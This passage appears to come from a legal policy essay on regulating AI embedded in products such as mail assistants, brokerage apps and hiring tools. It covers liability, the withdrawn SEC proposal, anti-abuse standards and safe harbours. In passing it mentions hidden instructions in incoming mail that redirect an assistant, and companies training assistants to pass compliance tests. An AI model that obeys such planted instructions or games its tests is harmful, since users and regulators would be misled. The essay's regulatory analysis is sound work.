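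The plaintiffs' case was also easier because the software was part of a car, which is plainly a product. American courts have not settled whether software alone is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the companion chatbot Character.AI over the app's design, but not over the ideas or expression in its answers. A summary that misses a symptom does not fit clearly into either category.

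### A duty that covered spreadsheets

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to act before anyone had to prove an injury. In July 2023 it voted three to two to propose a rule for brokers and investment advisers. It was concerned that trading apps and automated advisers could learn which prompts made customers trade more, and use them for the firm's profit. Each customer would lose a little and might never notice.

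The proposal applied to any "covered technology", meaning an analytical or computational function, algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment-related behaviour or outcomes. A firm that used one in dealing with investors would have had to evaluate that use for conflicts of interest. If a conflict put the firm's interests ahead of the investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Telling investors about it would not have been enough. Firms would also have needed written policies and records of each evaluation.

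This definition covered embedded AI, including a model that chose notifications inside a brokerage app and one built into software that an adviser bought from someone else. But it did not require a technology to use AI or pose any particular level of risk. Hester Peirce, one of the two commissioners who voted against, objected that it could include spreadsheets, commonly used software and mathematical formulas. The wording supported her objection, because an adviser's spreadsheet that projects retirement savings does guide an investment decision.

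The cost would have fallen more heavily on small firms. In a hypothetical example where each evaluation costs $2,000, an advisory firm with three staff, 200 clients, and 15 spreadsheets and calculators pays $30,000, or $150 a client. A broker with two million customers and 600 tools pays $1.2 million, or 60 cents a customer. The small firm pays 250 times as much per client, even though the SEC expected the problem in apps like the broker's. Small advisers could have stopped using helpful tools because nobody had time to document them.

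The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and said that any future rule on the subject would start with a new proposal. The proposal's breadth was probably not the only reason. The agency had new leadership after the 2024 election and withdrew 13 other proposals at the same time, some of which had nothing to do with technology. But the definition made the proposal easy to attack, even for people who shared the SEC's worry about trading apps. Brokers must still act in retail customers' best interest when they recommend an investment, though it is less clear that a prompt to open the app counts as a recommendation. Advisers owe their clients a broader duty of loyalty.

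The SEC could have used a narrower trigger, covering only systems that choose what to show each customer based on that customer's behaviour and that earn the firm more when the customer trades more. That would have included the notifications and left out the retirement spreadsheet. A broker could have avoided the trigger by no longer optimising its product for trading, which is what the SEC wanted.

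### Harms without a plaintiff

The gaps between these duties are easiest to see from the perspective of the person harmed. The table covers the EU, where the law is most complete.

| Harm from an embedded feature | Who could act under these open-ended duties | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A social network's image tool undresses a user's photo | The Commission, against the platform | Years of investigation |
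| A mail summary hides a symptom and a patient is injured | The patient, under the directive | Learning that a summary was involved |
| A mail assistant forwards a private file | Nobody, unless a covered kind of damage follows | The directive excludes a breach of privacy alone |
| A hiring assistant ranks women lower | Nobody | The directive excludes discrimination alone |
| A trading app's prompts cost each customer €40 a year | Nobody | The directive excludes financial loss |

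Other laws, including data protection and discrimination law, help with some of these, but they have obstacles of their own. For example, a woman who does not get an interview can't see how the assistant ranked her.

The trading app shows why private claims are a poor remedy for small losses. If five million customers each lose €40 a year, the total is €200 million, but few would hire a lawyer over €40. Where the law allows it, a group action could combine the claims, but each customer would still have to show that they would not have made a trade without the prompt. A regulator can estimate the total loss by comparing customers who received the prompts with those who did not, without knowing which individuals lost money.

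Liability can also be far too weak when the injuries are serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that faulty summaries injure 200 patients a year, with an average loss of €200,000, for a total of €40 million. One in ten of these patients learns that a summary was involved, a quarter of those sue, and half of those win. The company pays for 2.5 injuries a year, or €500,000. It would save money by not spending €3 million a year on better testing, even if that testing would prevent all the injuries.

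The directive makes it easier for patients to win once they have sued. Even if every patient who sued won, the company would pay only €1 million. More claims are lost at the start, because 180 of the 200 patients never suspect the software. If clinics had to keep each summary with the message and tell the patient whenever someone had relied on the summary, all 200 would know the software was involved. At the original chances of suing and winning, the company would then expect to pay €5 million, so spending €3 million on testing would be worthwhile.

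## Can a combination of rules and standards close the gaps?

Lawmakers can back a simple rule for ordinary cases with a standard aimed at companies that redesign their products to escape the rule. US tax law has combined rules and standards this way for decades, and that experience is a useful guide to how the approach might work for embedded AI.

### A rule with a standard behind it

The law professor David Weisbach defended this combination in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A tax authority must publish its rules first, so taxpayers can arrange their affairs around them. A gap that affects almost nobody when the rule takes effect may cost the government a great deal a few years later. Levmore, in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), describes this as the danger that uncommon transactions become common.

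A legislature that uses only rules must close each gap with another rule, which will have gaps of its own. An anti-abuse standard lets the government disregard the form of an arrangement that defeats the law's purpose. The original rule can then stay short, because few people will pay for a redesign they expect the government to ignore.

The imaginary law required a 500,000 audit of any mail assistant that could write to more than five people without asking. Company B avoided the audit by limiting its assistant to five people, losing 400,000 in sales. Suppose its engineers find that the assistant can write to five people, wait a second, and send the same message to the next five. The change costs 20,000 and brings back the danger of mass mailings. To prevent this with more rules, the legislature would have to decide how long the assistant must wait, whether a mailing list counts as one person,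 and what happens if two assistants share the work. It could instead add a one-sentence standard that any design that still allows mass mailing counts as exceeding the limit.

The sentence needs a penalty to have much effect. If the regulator catches 40% of such designs and only makes the company pay for the audit, the trick costs company B 20,000 plus 40% of 500,000, or 220,000 on average. That is still cheaper than a real limit. The trick becomes more expensive than a real limit once the fine on top of the audit exceeds 450,000.

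Two provisions of the EU AI Act already work roughly like this. Article 6(1a) excludes convenience features, and Article 6(1b) brings back those whose failure would endanger health and safety.

### Uncertainty and discretion

An anti-abuse standard makes the law less predictable, even for companies that are not trying to avoid it. A mail company unsure whether a regulator will consider its design abusive may drop a useful feature out of excessive caution, as it might under a vague duty of care. Levmore notes that the law can reduce this problem by including a safe harbour, meaning conduct it guarantees is acceptable.

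Anti-abuse provisions in tax law also usually protect only the government. It can argue that a transaction was really something else, but a taxpayer who chose the wrong form generally can't. Levmore compares this to an airline that gives away the seats of late passengers but owes passengers nothing when the plane is late. Letting taxpayers choose the best tax treatment in hindsight would cost the government revenue, and most would not want to pay higher rates to make up for it.

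This defence is weaker for safety laws, because excusing a harmless assistant from an audit leaves other people no worse off. A safety law could therefore let companies argue from substance too.

Judges have also applied anti-abuse doctrines inconsistently. Choi explains in *The substantive canons of tax law* that courts traditionally weigh the facts of the taxpayer's case without considering the tax statute, but some judges consider both. Some scholars reject the doctrines as judicial inventions with no basis in the statutes. Choi would turn them into presumptions about a statute's meaning that its text or purpose could rebut.

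It also matters who writes the standard. In 1995 the US Treasury issued a general anti-abuse regulation for partnership taxation. *Dodging the Taxman* (Jellum, 2015) argues that the regulation is unconstitutional. Congress put a similar test into a statute in 2010, so an agency did not have to claim the power for itself. An AI regulator would have stronger legal authority if the legislature wrote the standard and stated which danger it was meant to prevent.

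*Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) shows in a theoretical analysis that companies may comply with a vague standard even when the state lacks the capacity to enforce it. If a state never enforces a clear rule, companies learn that it can't or won't, and some begin to break the rule. With a vague standard, they can't tell whether the regulator is weak or considers their conduct lawful. That uncertainty could help an understaffed AI regulator with large companies that watch it closely, though not with small firms that pay it no attention.

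### The anti-circumvention article of the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) has a clause of this kind. The Act imposes detailed duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that run services such as app stores and search engines. To qualify, a company normally needs, among other things, a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13 forbids companies to split up a service through "contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to stay below the thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper, and can demand information as soon as it suspects the practice.

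Another paragraph of Article 13 forbids gatekeepers to undermine their duties, including through the design of an interface. It could apply to a company that lets users leave its app store but shows them an alarming warning first. In *Scare screens and dark patterns*, the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz calls the Act's very specific prohibitions both a strength and a weakness. They are relatively simple to apply, but companies can design around them more easily, which is why the Act needs Article 13.

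The best-known dispute of this type concerns Apple, which must allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple allowed them but required developers who wanted to use them to accept new business terms, including a fee for installations. In April 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that these terms discouraged developers from using the alternatives and therefore breached the duty. On the same day it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in other cases under the Act. The Commission based these findings on the specific duties, so they provide little evidence of how much Article 13 would cover by itself.

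Article 13 would need two changes to work for embedded AI. It forbids splitting a service to stay below a threshold, but an AI company may escape a duty by combining its assistant with something else. It also applies only to a handful of very large companies that the Commission already watches, while thousands of firms build AI into their products. An AI law could forbid companies to combine, divide or redescribe a feature to avoid a duty, unless the change also removes the danger the duty addresses.

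The AI laws of 2025 and 2026 described so far contain only narrow versions of such a clause. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat a hiring assistant as one system even if its maker had split it into parts, and California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Neither would stop a company from building an assistant into an exempt product.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, explain why companies might look for such gaps in the EU AI Act. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while breaking the law can bring very large fines. The cheapest course may therefore be to follow the Act's wording while defeating its purpose, which they call "avoision". Because the Act was still new, they had little evidence of companies doing this and relied on examples from other industries. When the EU began to regulate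 genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that the law did not cover.

### Principles first, rules later

Lawmakers can also introduce standards and rules at different times. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments begin with high-level principles for the developers of the most advanced AI models and move towards more specific rules over time. These principles are close to what lawyers call standards. Regulators and independent experts would closely oversee how developers applied them, and governments would urgently build up their own expertise.

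Schuett and colleagues place safety requirements on a spectrum of specificity, with "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" near the general end and a requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities according to a set protocol near the specific end. For nine safety practices, including model testing, security and the monitoring of misuse, they ask how specific each requirement should be and who should specify it. The right level of specificity can differ between practices and change over time.

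The same spectrum for the mail assistant might look like this:

| Level | Requirement | When it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The assistant must not send mail that the user would not want sent | Nobody yet knows how such failures happen |
| Intermediate | The assistant must resist hidden instructions in incoming mail | The cause is known, but the best defence is not |
| Rule | The assistant must ask before sending to a new address | A cheap defence has worked in many products |

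Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their recommendation and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Some of them hold for embedded AI, where the risks are changing quickly, many safety practices are new, and companies' incentives differ from the public interest. But they also assume that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is plausible for a large AI company but much less so for a small integrator. Regulators can also closely oversee a dozen or so developers but not thousands of integrators. By Schuett and colleagues' reasoning, small integrators probably need rules earlier than the companies whose models they license.

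Moving from principles to rules also requires someone to collect what companies learn. If 200 mail companies each discover that asking the user before sending to a new address prevents most leaks, but none of them reports it, the regulator has no basis for a rule. A principle should therefore come with a duty to report failures and the measures that fixed them.

### A separate rule for every situation

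The legal scholars Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect technology to remove the need to choose between the two. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, for every situation. Each person would receive the relevant command when they needed it. A micro-directive would be as clear as a rule and as closely tailored to the circumstances as a standard.

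For the mail program, the directive might require confirmation before a clinic's assistant sends an attachment to a new address, but not before it accepts a lunch invitation. Software could receive and follow thousands of such directives much more easily than people could.

The main criticism comes from Endicott and Yeung (2021), who argue in *The Death of Law?* that such a system would replace law with technological management. They think a state must treat people as able to decide for themselves, and that officials must be able to give reasons for what the state does. They accept some uses, such as having a machine assess each person's driving instead of applying a blood alcohol limit. The limit is easy to check but treats all drivers alike, though some are much more impaired than others at the same level. But they object to using data to decide who is competent to vote, or to replacing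 people's wills with predictions of what they would have wanted.

Safety requirements for a mail assistant seem closer to the driving example, because a company's freedom to design software matters less than a person's freedom to vote. Officials still need to give reasons, however. If a model requires one company to ask for confirmation and exempts its competitor, both companies can reasonably ask why, and an official who can only point to a pattern in the data has not answered them.

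Recent evidence suggests that AI can already apply some legal standards very consistently. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated with AI models an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had to decide which state's law governed a car accident. Kansas capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow the full $750,000. Some participants had to apply a rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply a standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Precedent indicated that this was the state where both people lived. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

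In this experiment, precedent had already settled most of the standard's content, but no court has decided how many urgent symptoms a mail summary may miss. Posner and Saran also caution that some judges may have been using the discretion a standard gives them, and that such departures from formal law may help the law develop.

Cheaper legal advice would still change how the costs of rules and standards compare. In the worked example, the standard cost 260,000 per product, of which 200,000 was for compliance and enforcement. If AI halved those compliance and enforcement costs, the standard would cost 160,000 per product against 200,000 for the rule, and it would be cheaper for any number of products. The rule's compliance costs could fall too, but they were only 50,000.

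### Three versions of the mail program

The next table compares six designs for three versions of the mail program. The first version suggests spellings with a small model on the user's computer. The second drafts replies and summarises threads with a licensed general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. The third uses the same licensed model to send messages and delete folders without asking.

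The combination takes its product exemption from US federal purchasing, its use of stated purpose from the EU AI Act, and its model thresholds from the EU and California. The function-level test comes from a hypothetical law on features that act without the user's confirmation. The host duty comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, once it applies in full, and defect liability comes from the new EU directive.

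| Version | Product exemption | Stated purpose | Model threshold | Function-level test | Host duty | Defect liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling suggestions | Exempt | Not high-risk | No duties | Not covered | Security duties | Applies, but injury is unlikely |
| Drafting and summaries | Probably exempt | Not high-risk if the company excludes listed uses; unsettled | EU duties for the developer only | Not covered | Security duties, perhaps a new assessment | Unsettled for a faulty summary |
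| Acting on the account | Probably exempt; unsettled if AI becomes the main reason to buy | Same as for drafting | Same as for drafting | Covered | Security duties, probably a new assessment | Likely for deleted family photos, none for a leak alone |

The stated-purpose and model-threshold tests don't distinguish an assistant that only drafts text from one that can also delete folders, though the second is more dangerous. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an AI agent's high-risk status under the EU AI Act depends on its use, not its architecture. New permissions therefore affect that status only if they lead to one of the listed uses.

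The unsettled entries for exemption and stated purpose depend on a test that OMB has not clarified and on Commission guidelines that were still in draft in late November. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's abstract criteria leave part of the risk assessment to providers and deployers, so companies may answer these questions differently until a court decides. The security duties would also not apply if people only opened the program in a browser.

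*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the AI Act as both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Its example is a developer that must document known biases in its training data but probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The mail company has the same difficulty predicting risks in clinics. The function-level test would not help the patient with chest pain, because a summary doesn't send or delete anything. To cover that case, a law would have to list summaries as a separate function and require tests of how often they leave out something urgent.

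### Measuring the function

A law based on function would apply its tests to the assistant as installed in the mail program, whatever the program's category or the model's size. The arguments that Microsoft and AT&T made about their bundles would therefore not help the mail company.

Companies are most likely to evade the rules by adding a confirmation step in which nobody reads the AI's output. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to add a "human veneer", a person who nominally approves the output, and then to argue that the system is no longer autonomous. People tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, so the danger may stay the same. A regulator could test the step by giving volunteers 200 drafts, 40 of them addressed to the wrong person. If the volunteers stopped only three of the 40, the step should not count as confirmation.

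A real confirmation step takes users time. If the assistant sends 400,000 messages a day and each confirmation takes three seconds, users spend about 333 hours a day confirming messages. At €20 an hour, that is €2.4 million a year. If only one message in ten goes to a new address, asking only about those would cut the cost to about €240,000, and people would probably read the prompts more carefully if they saw fewer.

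### Reassessing a feature after an update

Some laws already require a new assessment after a significant change, but a company can divide a large change into many small ones. Suppose the law requires reassessment if an update raises the success rate of hidden instructions by at least five percentage points. The mail company releases monthly updates that each raise the rate by one point. After a year the rate is 12 points higher, but no update has required reassessment.

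The law could prevent this by requiring the company to compare each update with the last assessed version. The company would then reassess the assistant in the fifth and tenth months. At €30,000 each, two assessments would cost €60,000 a year, against €360,000 for assessing all 12 updates. The company would also have to run a cheap automatic test every month to measure how much the assistant had changed since its last assessment.

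Another evasion would be to request every possible permission at the first assessment, so that later updates needed no new ones. Assessors could discourage this by assuming that the assistant will use every permission it has. A company that asked for permission to delete folders would then have to show that deletion was safe, even if the feature didn't exist yet.

The main risk of this approach is that some companies would put off fixing security flaws if a fix could trigger a €30,000 assessment. The law should let them release urgent fixes immediately and assess them afterwards.

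### A presumption with a safe harbour

A law could presume that a feature is dangerous if it reads messages from strangers and can send mail. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence, or avoid it by qualifying for a safe harbour, for example by requiring the assistant to ask the user before sending anything to a new address. Levmore gives an example from tax law, where a merger qualified for favourable treatment if the old owners received at least half of their payment in new shares. Other mergers could still qualify, but their owners had to argue for it.

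A small integrator could copy the safe harbour and get a clear answer without legal advice, while a large company with an unusual design could pay to make its case. The safe harbour would also give companies that want to redesign their products a reason to choose a design the regulator already considers safe.

Companies would probably try to satisfy the safe harbour's wording while weakening its effect. If passing a test were one of the conditions, they might train the assistant on the test. Levmore suggests "double blind" rules, in which the government fixes a rule in advance but hides part of it until people have acted. In one example, the government would announce that the holding period for a lower tax rate was between three months and five years, but reveal the exact period only after the end of the year. Anyone who held an asset for five years would be sure to qualify.

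For the mail assistant, the regulator could announce that the highest permitted failure rate is between 1% and 5%, and keep the exact figure and the test messages secret. An assistant that fails less than 1% of the time would be certain to pass, while a company aiming for 4.9% would risk failing the test. This discourages companies from designing products that barely meet the limit, but it also makes it harder for an honest company whose assistant fails 2% of the time to plan.

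The regulator's experts would have to spend time reviewing rebuttals, and large companies could submit hundreds of pages. The duty should apply while the regulator considers a rebuttal, as it does for the largest models in the EU. Otherwise, companies would gain from slowing the process.

### Notification as a first duty

The least burdensome of these fixes would require a company to tell the regulator when a release gives an AI feature a listed ability, or when the company decides that a feature falls just outside a law. The notice could be a one-page form naming the feature, the model behind it, its permissions and the reason for any claimed exemption.

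The regulator could then see which abilities were spreading before it wrote detailed rules about them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a related system for reporting harm after release. They note that existing regulators may be able to act on such reports without new powers specific to AI. Notices would also make injury reports more useful. If three clinics reported missed symptoms, the regulator could look up which other programs used the same model for summaries.

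The regulator's workload would be modest if the law limited notices to listed abilities. A regulator that received 3,000 notices a year and spent 15 minutes on each would need 750 hours, about half of one person's working year. If companies had to report every monthly update to those products, reviewing the notices would take 9,000 hours, and staff might well stop reading carefully.

Companies could evade the duty by not reporting a feature or by describing it vaguely. The regulator would have to install a sample of popular products and compare what their assistants can do with what the companies reported. Failure to report would be fairly easy to deter because complying costs so little. If the form costs €500 to complete and the regulator checks one product in 20, a fine of just over €10,000 is enough to make the expected fine exceed the cost of the form. If the duty instead required a €500,000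 audit, the fine would have to exceed €10 million at the same rate of checking, which a small integrator could not pay.
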